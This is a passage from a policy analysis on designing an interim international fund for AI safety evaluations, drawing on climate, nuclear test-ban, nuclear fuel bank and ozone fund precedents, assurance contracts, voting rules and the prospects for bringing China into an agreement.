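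On 4 June 2019 the Strategic Climate Fund's committee could trigger the fund's sunset clause, delete it or postpone the decision. Members from recipient countries wanted to delete it, and 47 recipient countries had signed a statement asking for more money. The Climate Investment Funds' *Summary of the Co-Chairs* (2019) says the committee found no consensus for triggering or deleting the clause. The committee postponed the discussion indefinitely and did not expect to return to it without "a significant change in circumstances". The Clean Technology Fund also postponed its decision. The Bretton Woods Project's *Climate Investment Funds quietly postpone decision on how to implement sunset clause* (2019) reported that France and Sweden abstained and that the funds could seek new money from January 2020.

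By then contributors had put in $8.1 billion, the committees had committed $7.6 billion of it, and $3.16 billion had reached projects, according to the Climate Investment Funds' *Summary of Key Activities* (2019). With only about $500 million uncommitted, the decision mainly affected whether the funds could raise more.

Supporters of the funds had a good argument for keeping them open: the Green Climate Fund did a somewhat different job. It wanted projects that were nearly ready and already had guaranteed money from a development bank, while the older funds also paid for preparation. The Strategic Climate Fund had a queue of unfunded projects worth nearly $1.9 billion. The World Bank was the only development bank seeking Green Climate Fund money for any of them, and it was asking for $155 million for five. But the Strategic Climate Fund had created much of this queue itself. In 2014 and 2015,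 when its members were already discussing closure, it invited 25 more countries to draw up plans without having a large new sum to pay for them.

The voting rule made closure harder still. The Clean Technology Fund's committee has eight decision-making members from contributor countries and eight from recipient countries. It decides by consensus, so one member can block a proposal. The fund stays open unless all 16 accept closure, which favours those who want to continue. If each member independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting closure, all 16 would accept only 44 per cent of the time.

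In December 2024 the Clean Technology Fund replaced its closure clause with one that says the committee "may decide" to close the fund, without tying that decision to any event. The Climate Investment Funds' *Governance Framework for the Clean Technology Fund* (2024) also lets a new company raise money for the fund by selling bonds. The framework includes a review every five years, but a fund that has started borrowing from investors is no longer temporary in any useful sense.

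An AI fund could instead close on a set date unless its board votes to extend it. If an extension required consensus, one hostile contributor could close a useful fund, so a two-thirds vote would be safer.

### Handing over to a body that may never exist

A handover clause takes effect when a successor is ready and agrees to take over. Both governing bodies normally have to certify this, because the successor inherits contracts and staff as well as any leftover funds. The arrangement fails if the successor never appears, declines the role (as the UN could with Harris and Deb's three-year institution) or wants to do something else, as the Green Climate Fund partly did.

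The test-ban Commission has been waiting for its successor since 1996. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified. Since 1999 governments have held a conference every two years to press for more ratifications, and the 2025 conference was the fourteenth.

The Commission has meanwhile grown into a substantial organisation. It had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025, according to the French text of a CTBTO conference report (2025), and its 2026 budget is $139.31 million, according to the CTBTO's *The Organization*. The treaty's worldwide network has more than 300 monitoring stations. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reported that Germany has called the network a "smoke detector" and that it also gives early warning of earthquakes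 and tsunamis.

An interim body can do much of its intended job without ever becoming permanent, but inspectors can't demand access to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. An AI fund in the same position could test models for decades without anyone gaining the power to stop their release.

The Commission also differs from most interim bodies in getting most of its budget from assessed contributions, which signatories agreed to pay before the treaty was in force. States could fund an AI body this way as soon as they had signed a treaty, without waiting years for ratification, but they would still have to agree on a treaty first.

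Assessed contributions have not made the Commission's budget secure. In late 2025 its members adopted a 2026–2027 budget with no nominal growth. At 3 per cent inflation, a flat budget loses nearly 6 per cent of its purchasing power in two years. The Commission's head called voluntary support "increasingly critical" in its annual report (CTBTO, 2026).

Interim bodies have had at least one success. A permanent fund replaced the interim ozone fund after about two years, but the interim fund's founders already had a treaty in force.

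### Pledges that bind only if others pledge

Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million and is worth $40 million to each contributor. The organisers ask each government for $20 million and set a deadline. If pledges fall short of $100 million by then, everyone gets a refund. The trustee certifies the result by counting signed contribution agreements, and it holds any early payments separately so that it can return them.

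With exactly five possible contributors, the programme can go ahead only if all five pledge, and pledging is never worse than refusing. A government that pledges gains $20 million if the other four also pledge, and gets its money back if any of them refuses. A government that refuses gains nothing, whatever the others do.

This changes if there is a sixth possible contributor and the programme still needs only five. The table shows one government's net gain in millions of dollars, assuming a sixth payment would add nothing useful.

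| Other governments that pledge | Five possible contributors: pledge | Five possible contributors: refuse | Six possible contributors: pledge | Six possible contributors: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Five | – | – | 20 | 40 |

If the other five pay, the sixth government gains $40 million if it refuses and $20 million if it pays. The programme could still go ahead with five payers, but every government would prefer to be the one that doesn't pay. Suppose they can't coordinate, and each pledges with the same probability. Pledging and refusing are equally attractive when that probability is five-sixths, and the total then falls short about 26 per cent of the time.

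The organisers could restore the original incentive by naming five governments and requiring all of them to pledge. But then any one of the five could block the fund. If the list included both the United States and China, an unrelated dispute between them could end the attempt.

Even with five governments, all may also refuse to pledge because each expects the others to refuse and so has no reason to pledge itself. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, notes that even a small drawback to pledging makes this problem worse. For a government, the drawback might be the staff time required or the embarrassment of having joined a fund that never opened.

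The refund threat also has to be believable. Tabarrok limits his analysis to goods with one sensible size, such as a bridge, because half a bridge is useless. But in AI testing, $80 million buys most of what $100 million buys. If four governments pledge and the fifth refuses, the organisers will be tempted to keep the $80 million and run a smaller programme. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, each government gets $32 million of benefit. The government that refused keeps all of it because it paid nothing, whereas pledging would have left it with a net gain of only $20 million. So the threshold works only if the organisers would return $80 million that could pay for useful tests.

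### A bonus for pledging to a fund that fails

Tabarrok's remedy for pessimism is the dominant assurance contract, which pays pledgers a bonus if pledges fall short of the required total. Suppose the organisers of the five-government fund offer each pledger $1 million on top of its refund. A government that pledges then gains $20 million if the other four pledge and $1 million if any of them doesn't. A government that refuses gains nothing. Pledging is better whatever a government expects the others to do, so it is a dominant strategy. All five should therefore pledge, in which case the organisers don't have to pay the bonus.

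The bonus doesn't remove free-riding when there are six possible contributors, since a government that refuses still gains $40 million if the other five pay. But it rules out the outcome where everyone refuses, because a lone pledger would collect $1 million. If no government chooses at random, in Tabarrok's model exactly five pledge and the sixth free-rides. The fund would get its $100 million, though the five that paid would have reason to resent the sixth.

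In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur provides the bonus money and profits by charging more than the good costs to produce. Here the entrepreneur could charge each of the five governments almost $40 million, although competition between entrepreneurs would push the price back towards $20 million. A philanthropic donor is a more plausible source for a safety fund. The fund would miss its total only if four or fewer governments pledged, so the donor would risk at most $4 million. It could deposit that sum with the trustee in advance and get it back if the fund opened. A developer would be a worse choice, because governments that had failed to fund tests of its models would then collect money from it.

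The main problem is uncertainty about what the fund is worth to each government. In Tabarrok's example, there are many contributors, whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The entrepreneur's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time, and its bonus is about as large as the payment requested. At that ratio, a donor backing four $20 million pledges could owe $80 million in bonuses. *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that these contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

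Cason and Zubrickas found experimentally in 2017 that the contract increased the provision of public goods, according to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). But players in an experiment can commit their own money, while a minister's pledge may need a vote in the legislature. Tabarrok also assumes that courts can enforce the contract. A $1 million bonus is unlikely to persuade a finance ministry that objects to the fund on principle. It might help where governments like the fund but doubt that the others will contribute.

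### The nuclear fuel bank

Under a matching offer, a donor might pay $1 for every $2 that others pay, up to a limit. The trustee certifies each payment when the cash arrives, and the donor keeps any money it doesn't need for matching. Without a minimum total, the fund can open with too little money to be useful. Contributors can also relabel money they would have spent anyway as new contributions. Under the Clean Technology Fund's rules, contributor countries are asked to ensure that their money is additional to existing aid, so each country checks its own contribution.

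The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity, made an offer that worked as a threshold pledge, though it looked like a match. On 19 September 2006 it promised $50 million, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The money was for a reserve of reactor fuel that countries could draw on if their normal supplies failed, so that fewer of them would build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

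NTI would contribute only if, within two years, member states contributed another $100 million in cash or uranium and the IAEA approved the reserve. NTI left everything else to the IAEA and its members. If states had contributed only $90 million, NTI would have owed nothing, whereas a one-for-two match would have required it to pay $45 million.

The United States approved $50 million in December 2007, which could help release the pledge, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *NTI Co-Chairman Sam Nunn Praises U.S. Commitment of $50 Million*. Norway promised $5 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and the European Union up to €25 million. Kuwait completed the sum with $10 million in March 2009, six months after the original deadline, which NTI had extended by a year.

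NTI itself announced that its money condition had been met. It valued the European pledge at $32 million, which brought the states' total to $107 million, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Warren E. Buffett*. A stricter certifier might have decided differently. The IAEA's later list puts the American contribution at $49 million, and up to €5 million of the European money was for security. With that American figure and without the security money, the total at the same exchange rate is $99.6 million. No one seems to have objected, but contributors with less goodwill could have argued about it for months.

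The money then depended on the IAEA's board approving the reserve. Horner and Meier reported in *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* that several of the board's 35 members balked in June 2009 because they feared the fuel bank was a first step towards limiting their right to enrich uranium. Each time the IAEA asked for an extension, NTI considered whether the plan's prospects were likely to improve. If they weren't, its vice president Corey Hinderstein said, "then we have to say, 'What are we waiting for?'" NTI granted two more one-year extensions.

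The IAEA board approved the fuel bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. The approval came 21 months after the funding condition was met and more than four years after the original pledge.

It is hard to tell how much the deadline helped. In September 2010 the American energy secretary, Steven Chu, warned that the money would be "at risk" without a decision soon. But an American official said another reason for acting then was that supporters had concluded they would never get consensus (Horner, in *Countries Aim for Fuel Bank Endorsement*). NTI's first three deadlines had all passed without a loss to anyone, so the fourth can't have been much of a threat. But if NTI had kept strictly to its first deadline, it would have withdrawn in 2008, and there might be no fuel bank. The one-year extensions at least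 made NTI reconsider its pledge regularly.

After approval, the IAEA still needed a site and fuel. It signed an agreement with Kazakhstan in August 2015 and opened the storage building in August 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. The first uranium arrived in October 2019, 13 years after the pledge. An AI fund could not wait that long between raising money and using it, because a test designed for today's AI models, unlike a reserve of uranium, would probably not be useful 13 years later.

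In 2020 the IAEA told the United States that it did not expect to use the full American contribution to the fuel bank. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *NNSA reallocates $10 million toward peaceful uses of nuclear technology* (2022) reported that the United States redirected about $10 million to other IAEA projects, including cancer treatment in developing countries. If an AI fund's founders don't decide in advance where leftover money goes, a large contributor may redirect it to its own priorities at the time. Unused computing credits may also expire before anyone can transfer them.

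### Releasing money in stages

The test-ban Commission and the fuel bank both had to wait for governments. Staged release addresses a different risk: that a recipient takes the money and does poor work. The board approves the whole grant, but the trustee pays each part only after the recipient reaches an agreed milestone. If the recipient misses a milestone, the unpaid part goes back into the pool for other projects. Coefficient Giving attached similar conditions to part of its grant to Resolution.

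Conditional funding can distort safety research if the milestone depends on a favourable result. Suppose an evaluator gets $4 million to develop a test and will get another $6 million if a second laboratory reproduces its results. A failed replication would cost the evaluator 60 per cent of the grant, so it has a reason to choose an easy test. The fund should instead pay once the second laboratory has finished its attempt, whatever the result.

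A contributor that certifies the milestone could use that power to punish a report it dislikes. An outside reviewer should therefore decide whether the evaluator has done the work, and the trustee should already hold the cash.

The Clean Technology Fund applies a similar idea to contributors. A government can sign for its full contribution even if part of it still depends on approval by its legislature. If the government doesn't make at least the minimum contribution unconditional within 18 months, it cannot apply for a committee seat for the next term. This gives governments a reason to seek the money from their legislatures without the fund having to take them to court. An AI fund could copy the rule, but it would have little effect on a contributor that doesn't want a seat.

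### When an AI fund should close

The signing of a treaty is too early to close an AI fund, though it is an appealing trigger because everyone can see it happen. A nuclear monitoring fund that closed on signature would have ended in 1996, before there was a monitoring network to hand over. Entry into force is a better trigger, and it's easy to certify because the official who keeps the treaty's records announces the date. Even then, a new AI body might not have working tests, as the gaps in Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty suggest.

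The founders could instead choose an event that an auditor can check in the successor's accounts. The fund might close once the successor has received a full year of assessed contributions and has signed contracts for the evaluations the fund pays for. An outside auditor should certify this, because the fund's staff could lose their jobs when the successor is ready and so have a reason to find that the successor isn't ready.

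Since the event may never happen, the fund also needs a fixed end date. Five years would be reasonable, with extensions of no more than two years at a time. The founders should write the date into every contribution agreement as well as the fund's rules. The trustee could then keep using a contributor's money after that date only if the contributor signed again, so the board could not simply postpone the decision, as the climate funds' committees did. A large contributor could still leave, but it would have to do so openly and at a known time.

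A short fixed term makes it harder to hire people. There seems to be little direct evidence on this for AI evaluators. The test-ban Commission has recruited hundreds of people to a provisional organisation, but it is an imperfect guide because it has assessed income and no closing date, which a three-year fund would not have.

A shorter fund is likely to lose more of its term to hiring and departures. Suppose a fund takes six months to hire a team, and the team spends the last six months looking for other jobs. A three-year fund would have its team's full attention for two years, or 67 per cent of its term. A seven-year fund losing the same year would have it for 86 per cent. The best candidates may not apply to the shorter fund, since many could earn far more at a developer. The fund could partly compensate by hiring people on leave from universities or national institutes, who would have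 jobs to go back to.

A three-year limit also makes it harder to fund longer evaluation work, such as developing a reliable test or running a trial with non-experts. The fund could still pay for many tests of individual models, which may take only a few weeks each. But if a study lasts 24 months and all payments must end after three years, the fund has to approve it by the end of the first year. Setting up the fund takes six months, which leaves only six months to approve any such study.

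The founders can fix this by setting a later deadline for paying grants than for approving them. Under the Strategic Climate Fund's sunset clause, for example, the trustee would have kept managing the money after new grants had stopped. If an AI fund could approve grants for three years and pay them out for two more, it would have 30 months, instead of six, to approve 24-month studies. The trustee would have to set aside the full cost of each study when the board approved it, so much of the balance would be committed by the third year. The board might then have little left for urgent tests if a dangerous new model appeared.

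## Whether early money brings states into an agreement or keeps them out

An interim fund can hand over its work only if states eventually reach an agreement, and the fund can make an agreement more or less likely. Suppose it trains evaluators in twenty countries, and they get used to running the same tests and trusting one another's results. A government that later considers a treaty then has less to build and less to fear, so joining is easier. But if the fund also offers its services to everyone, states that stay out of the treaty get much of what it would have given them without accepting any duties. A minister who dislikes the treaty can also claim that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

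An example with invented numbers shows how these effects compete. Suppose a state would receive benefits worth 10 in total as a member of an agreement and would give up 6 to join. If it would get nothing by staying out, joining leaves it 4 better off.

| What the interim fund does | Value of membership | Cost of joining | What outsiders get | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fund exists | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
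| Gives outsiders a lot | 10 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Gives outsiders a little | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Gives outsiders a little and makes joining cheaper | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The fund makes joining more attractive only if it lowers the cost of joining by more than it raises the benefit to outsiders. If the state gets 5 for nothing as an outsider but a net 4 as a member, it does better by staying out. This leaves the other states worse off, since they wanted it to join because its developers' models could harm them.

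Complacency lowers the value a state places on membership in the agreement. If its parliament comes to think the fund has handled the problem, and values membership at 7 instead of 10, the state's net gain from joining falls from 3 to zero.

### What to publish and what to keep for members

Withholding safety findings would be a bad way to recruit members, even though the table seems to favour secrecy because outsiders benefit from published results without joining. If the fund discovers that a widely used model can help someone attack a power grid, its members are safer when outsiders know too, because an attack launched from a non-member country can hurt people in member countries. Secret results would also do little to persuade a sceptical government, because nobody outside the fund could check them.

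The fund can instead publish its findings, except for weapon-related details, and reserve for members the services that cost money each time it provides them. These include training places, computing time, and staff to help a regulator test its own hospital or tax systems. Members could also vote on what the fund tests next.

The fund could also sensibly restrict test questions. A developer can spoil a test by training a model on published questions, so the fund has a good safety reason to keep them private. It can share them with members' institutes under agreed security rules. These restrictions would be compatible with the public repository that the Paris signatories promised.

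A small state that only wants to know whether a model is safe to buy will still get most of what it needs for free. The fund can do little to prevent this without defeating its purpose.

### How the ozone fund opened before its legal basis

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came into force early in 1989 without China or India. Both were increasing their production of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. China had twelve CFC factories in 1989 and India had four (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India wanted rich countries to pay for the switch to other chemicals.

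In June 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members adopted an amendment in London that included a permanent fund for this purpose. The amendment needed twenty ratifications, which would take time, so the members also created an interim fund. *Decision II/8*, in the records of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set the interim fund's term from 1 January 1991 to the end of 1993, or until the permanent arrangement existed. Nearly six months after the interim fund opened, only two states had ratified the amendment, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991).

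The Montreal Protocol's fund had a budget of $160 million over three years, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined the treaty (UNEP's *Annex IV*). The clause named no countries, but UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, had told the London meeting that two of the absent countries held over a third of humanity, which could only mean China and India. Britain similarly offered at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals joined (UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records both statements).

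Rich members' shares followed the UN's scale of dues and were capped at 25 per cent. The United States therefore owed $13.3 million a year and the Soviet Union $6.3 million, according to UNEP's *Annex IV*. The board had seven developing countries and seven others, and normally decided by consensus. Its first members included the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil, Egypt and Mexico. China and India could not have seats until they joined.

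They could not get project money either, because the fund paid only for developing countries that had joined the treaty. In 1992 the board ruled that a country could claim only for costs incurred after joining, and that the fund would pay nothing for firms wholly owned by non-members. A country that was going to convert its factories anyway could therefore lose money by waiting to join.

Outsiders did get help with preparation. Before China joined, UN experts helped it study how to phase out the chemicals and draw up a three-year plan. The World Bank also prepared work in non-member countries so that it could respond quickly once they joined. This resembles the last row of the table, since the help made joining cheaper and was worth little to a country that stayed out.

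China formally joined on 14 June 1991. Members then added $20 million to the budget for each of the next two years, bringing the total to $200 million. By June 1991 the treaty had 71 members, 17 of which had joined since the London meeting. India followed in June 1992, according to Down To Earth's *Indian report will stir up Copenhagen meet*. That December, the British government described a "US$240 million fund" in a parliamentary answer recorded by Hansard (1992), so the full extra $80 million had been added.

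The permanent fund quickly replaced the interim one. Enough states had ratified the amendment by August 1992, and on 25 November the members established the permanent fund in UNEP's *Decision IV/18* (1992). Under the interim fund's rules, its remaining money went to the permanent fund.

By October 1992 contributors had paid only $75.1 million of the $126.7 million they had pledged for 1991 and 1992, or 59 per cent, according to UNEP's *Report by the Chairman of the Executive Committee* (1992). Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* listed France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands among the countries in arrears, but the British government told parliament that the $3.4 million it had paid covered its full share of projects approved up to June. An AI fund's contribution agreements should therefore state whether money is due on a fixed date or only when a project needs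 it.

### Why China and India joined

By the time China joined, the fund had received only $12.7 million and approved $7.9 million of work, so finished projects cannot have persuaded China to join. Its delegate had promised in June 1990, six months before the fund opened, to recommend ratifying the amended treaty. A believable promise of future payments probably persuaded it. The early money helped make that promise believable, because by 1991 the promise had a budget, an office and a board behind it.

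Pfluger considers such payments the dominant factor for both countries. But the treaty also restricted trade with non-members, and Chinese exporters of products such as refrigerators wanted to keep their foreign customers. China's environmental agency also had a reason to support joining, because running the projects would bring it training and authority.

India was more reluctant. Two-thirds of the businesses using the chemicals were small or informal, and officials feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make. In Pfluger's account, India joined to get the payments and avoid the trade restrictions. Because the payments and the threat of restrictions applied at the same time, it is impossible to tell how many countries would have joined for the money alone.

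The money was also distributed unevenly. By May 1997 the interim and permanent funds had allocated about $570 million to projects in more than 100 countries, and China had received almost $150 million of it, according to GAO's *International Environment*, a report by the US Congress's auditors. India had hoped for $2 billion but had received just over $10 million by mid-1995 (Sharma (1995), in *The phase continues*). That hope was unrealistic, because the Multilateral Fund's budget for all countries in 1994–1996 was $510 million. Still, a state that joins for the money and gets half a per cent of what it expected will be harder to recruit next time.

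AI safety lacks two things that made the ozone fund work, the first being a treaty for the fund to operate under. When the interim ozone fund opened, some 60 countries responsible for over 90 per cent of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals had already accepted binding limits, so a country that joined knew what it was agreeing to. A state that joined an interim AI fund today would be accepting whatever duties the fund's founders had written.

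The second is a known substitute. Several governments declared in 1990 that better alternatives to CFCs were available. Some of these were still expensive or hard to obtain, but the fund could estimate the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory and pay it. No one can give a similar estimate for making a frontier model safe. An AI fund can price a test or a salary, but it can't offer to cover a country's full cost of compliance.

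The United States can put trade pressure on other states over AI because it controls exports of advanced chips. But a trade restriction draws a state into an agreement only if joining removes the restriction. The United States uses the chip controls to hold back a rival, and it has not offered to lift them in return for cooperation on safety.

### Whether one contributor's money attracts others

Charities have tested early and matched gifts much more carefully than governments have. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007) reports an experiment in which the economists Dean Karlan and John List wrote to more than 50,000 past donors to an American non-profit and offered to match the gifts of some, chosen at random. The offer raised income per letter by 19 per cent, not counting the matching money. Offering $3 for each dollar given worked no better than offering $1.

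A match can also replace some of the money it was meant to attract. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul tested this with the Bavarian State Opera in *Matched fundraising* (2011). Some operagoers learned only that a donor had already made a large gift, while others learned that the donor would match what they gave. People gave more of their own money when they heard only about the gift than when they were offered a match, which seems to have led some to decide that a smaller donation would do.

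Government grants can also crowd out private giving. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011) and found that other donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of grant money. Charities that received a grant did less fundraising, which accounted for almost all of the drop.

Governments differ from operagoers because they care about votes, rivals and allies as well as the cause. The last study may apply best to an interim fund because it concerns the behaviour of the organisation that receives the money. A fund with $70 million from a few donors has little immediate need for governments, and its staff may prefer running tests to spending months visiting finance ministries. The founders could counter this by reserving part of the budget for recruiting states and requiring the director to report on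 recruitment every year.

The studies also suggest spending a lead gift on something visible before using it to match other contributions. A donor with $20 million might pay for the first year of tests and publish the results, then ask governments to pay for the second.

### A coalition without China

The newest grouping of states in this field is about supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative started in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals, energy and other inputs that AI depends on. Anews reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

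The Pax Silica signatories plan five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience, according to the State Department announcement in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The announcement mentions neither a common fund nor model testing. By "security" it largely means stopping theft and smuggling and protecting ports, power and networks. The security and resilience group could take up model testing later, but until it does, a government that counts its Pax Silica work as a contribution to frontier safety would be doing what critics of early money fear.

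Pax Silica would still be an attractive host for a safety fund. It already includes several likely contributors, among them all four members of the Quad, and it can offer partners better access to American technology, which outsiders don't get automatically. A Gulf state that wants chips might accept common safety tests in exchange. In the table's terms, the fund would offer members a lot and outsiders very little.

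China would probably stay out of a fund run through Pax Silica. The declaration reaffirms cooperation to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", which would make inviting evaluators from Beijing awkward. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to the signing by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, as paraphrased in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A separate fund that any state could join on the same published terms would avoid the problem, and Pax Silica's members could still pay into it.

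### What could bring China in

Money brought China into the ozone treaty, but it won't bring China into an AI safety agreement. The ozone fund paid to convert factories in China when it was a poor country. China now has frontier developers, and one of them could lose more by delaying a major model than a safety fund would spend in a year. If contributions were based on wealth or computing power, China would also be one of the largest contributors, so joining would cost it money.

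China wants advanced chips far more than it wants testing grants. The United States announced new restrictions on those chips days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China threatened to retaliate. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. No safety fund could offer China chips, and a fund that depended on a chip deal would fail if the deal collapsed.

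A seat on the fund's board is a more realistic offer. The United States and the Soviet Union sat together on the ozone board in the last months of the Cold War, and when the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took over its seat and financial obligations. The precedent has limits, since neither country expected refrigerants to decide a military contest. China objects to institutions designed without it, so a seat is worth more to Beijing if it gets one before the fund's board has chosen its methods. The founders could reserve a seat for China from the start and invite Chinese scientists to observe in the meantime.

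The seat would need to come with duties. If China could help choose tests for American models without running the same tests on its own models, it would have most of the benefits of membership and little reason to accept further obligations. American developers would also object, with some justification.

Shared test methods could benefit both sides without giving either access to the other's laboratories. The two countries' institutes would each run the same test on their own developers' models and exchange summaries of the results. Neither side could fully verify the other's summary, but a shared method would at least show whether the two governments measure the same danger in the same way. It would also make a later treaty easier to join, because the treaty's inspectors could start with tests both sides already used.

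The US and Chinese governments have shown some interest in cooperating on AI safety. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover ways to share testing methods and warn each other about safety problems, VOA reported, citing Reuters. The incident channel the two governments had discussed in September was not yet working at that point. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

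Trump used the same trip to oppose global rules that he thought could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A fund that only develops tests has no power to regulate, so that objection might not apply to it. The U.S. government would still have to let American experts share their methods, and some methods for finding dangerous capabilities also show how to bring them out.

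The ozone fund let rich countries meet up to 20 per cent of their contribution through approved projects with individual developing countries, an arrangement that would be worth copying. An AI fund could credit China for work that a Chinese institute did to a common specification, as long as the fund could inspect the results. China would then not have to send large sums to a foreign account.

The founders could also copy the practice of making more money available when more countries join. Suppose an AI fund has $100 million and its contributors promise another $50 million only if China joins and accepts the common tests. The extra money would pay for extending the tests to Chinese models and the Chinese language. A promise of $50 million is unlikely to persuade China to join, but it would show that the founders had planned for its membership, and the fund would be ready to expand at once.

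The case of China's environmental agency also shows that a fund can create allies inside a government. An AI fund that gave a Chinese testing institute a recognised role would give the institute's staff a reason to argue for deeper cooperation. The same could happen in Washington, where government testers also compete with other agencies for influence.

### What states without frontier developers would want

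Payments and services could do much to bring most other countries into an agreement. These countries have no frontier developer to protect, so they would face little political difficulty in joining, but many have nobody who can run a test or understand a long technical report. The ozone fund paid for developing countries' representatives to attend board meetings and gave limited support to the national offices that managed the phase-out.

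An AI fund could do this fairly cheaply. If a testing office with three people and some computing time cost $500,000 a year, the fund could support 40 of them for $20 million. The offices could test models in local languages, which developers and large institutes may neglect, and send the results to the fund. In return, their governments could agree to report serious incidents and to require the common tests for AI systems they buy. A later treaty could build on these commitments, and a state that left the fund would lose its office.

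These states also matter because a developer could move to one of them to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. A country with cheap energy and new data centres but no frontier developer today might host one in three years. Persuading that country to join would be easier now, before it has a profitable company to defend.

Paying small states to join could make a weak fund look successful, since it could gain forty members without any of them having authority over a frontier model. In London in 1990, Tolba reported both the number of members in the ozone treaty and their share of the world's production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI fund could likewise report, alongside its member count, the share of frontier developers whose home governments had accepted its tests.

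## Who may decide how the money is spent

Forty governments could join an AI fund that lets its two largest contributors choose every grant. The other members would have good reason to ask why those two should have the right to decide.

The right to decide how the money is spent could come from giving everyone affected a fair say, either directly or through somebody they can remove. It could also come from making decisions that turn out well. Political scientists call the first input legitimacy and the second output legitimacy. A parliament keeps its right to make laws even after it passes a foolish one, because voters chose it. A weather service depends much more on results, and few people care who sits on its board as long as the forecasts are good.

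Before a treaty exists, an interim fund can claim fair participation only among its members, who agreed to its rules and to let it act for them with their own money. It cannot claim to act for states that never joined, even if one of them is home to a developer whose models the fund wants to test.

The fund starts without results, but it can produce some fairly soon. If its evaluator finds a dangerous flaw, a second laboratory reproduces the finding and the developer fixes the model, people have a reason to trust the fund whoever sits on its board. But good results don't give it the right to decide how much risk the public should accept, because people who agree on what a test found can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Before a treaty, the fund therefore has a decent claim to investigate models but a weak claim to set limits on them.

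### Three voting rules for ten members

Suppose ten members put a total of $100 million into a fund. Two give $35 million each, together 70 per cent of the money, and the other eight give $3.75 million each. The table shows which members can pass a grant, and which can block one, under three voting rules.

| Voting rule | Who can pass a grant | Who can block a grant |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, six votes needed | Any six members | Any five members |
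| Votes by contribution, more than half needed | Both large members, or one large and five small | Both large members, or one large and four small |
| Double majority: 60% of members and 60% of contributions | Both large members and four small, or one large and seven small | Both large members, one large and two small, or any five members |

If each member has one vote, six small members who together paid in $22.5 million could spend the whole $100 million on work that both large members oppose. They could probably do it only once, because the large members would stop paying. If votes are weighted by contribution, the eight small members can't pass or block anything when the two large ones agree, so they have little reason to attend.

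Under the double majority, the two large members need the support of four small ones to pass a grant, and the small members need at least one large one. This also makes grants easier to block. If every grant needed this majority, members might still be debating whether to fund tests of a model when its developer released it.

The result also depends on how the two large members split their 70 per cent. If one gave $45 million and the other $25 million, the larger could block any grant by itself, because the other members together would have contributed only 55 per cent. Under a 60 per cent rule, any member with more than 40 per cent of the money has a veto.

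### How the Global Environment Facility changed its rules

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, adopted this double majority after a long dispute. *Restructuring the Global Environment Facility* (Sjoberg 1999) traces the fund to September 1989, when France's finance minister offered 900 million francs over three years for an environmental programme at the World Bank. In November 1990, 27 delegations, nine of them from developing countries, agreed on a three-year pilot, which began in 1991 with about $1 billion. Like an interim AI fund, the GEF opened before the agreements it would later serve, while governments were still negotiating the conventions on climate change and biodiversity.

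The founders wanted to move fast and avoid creating a new bureaucracy, so they gave the work to the World Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and UNEP, with few formal rules. The World Bank held the money, ran the fund from day to day, called the members' meetings and prepared their agenda. It was also responsible for the investment projects, which made up most of the work, so it had a large part in supervising itself. A country that wanted to take part in decisions had to contribute roughly $5 million.

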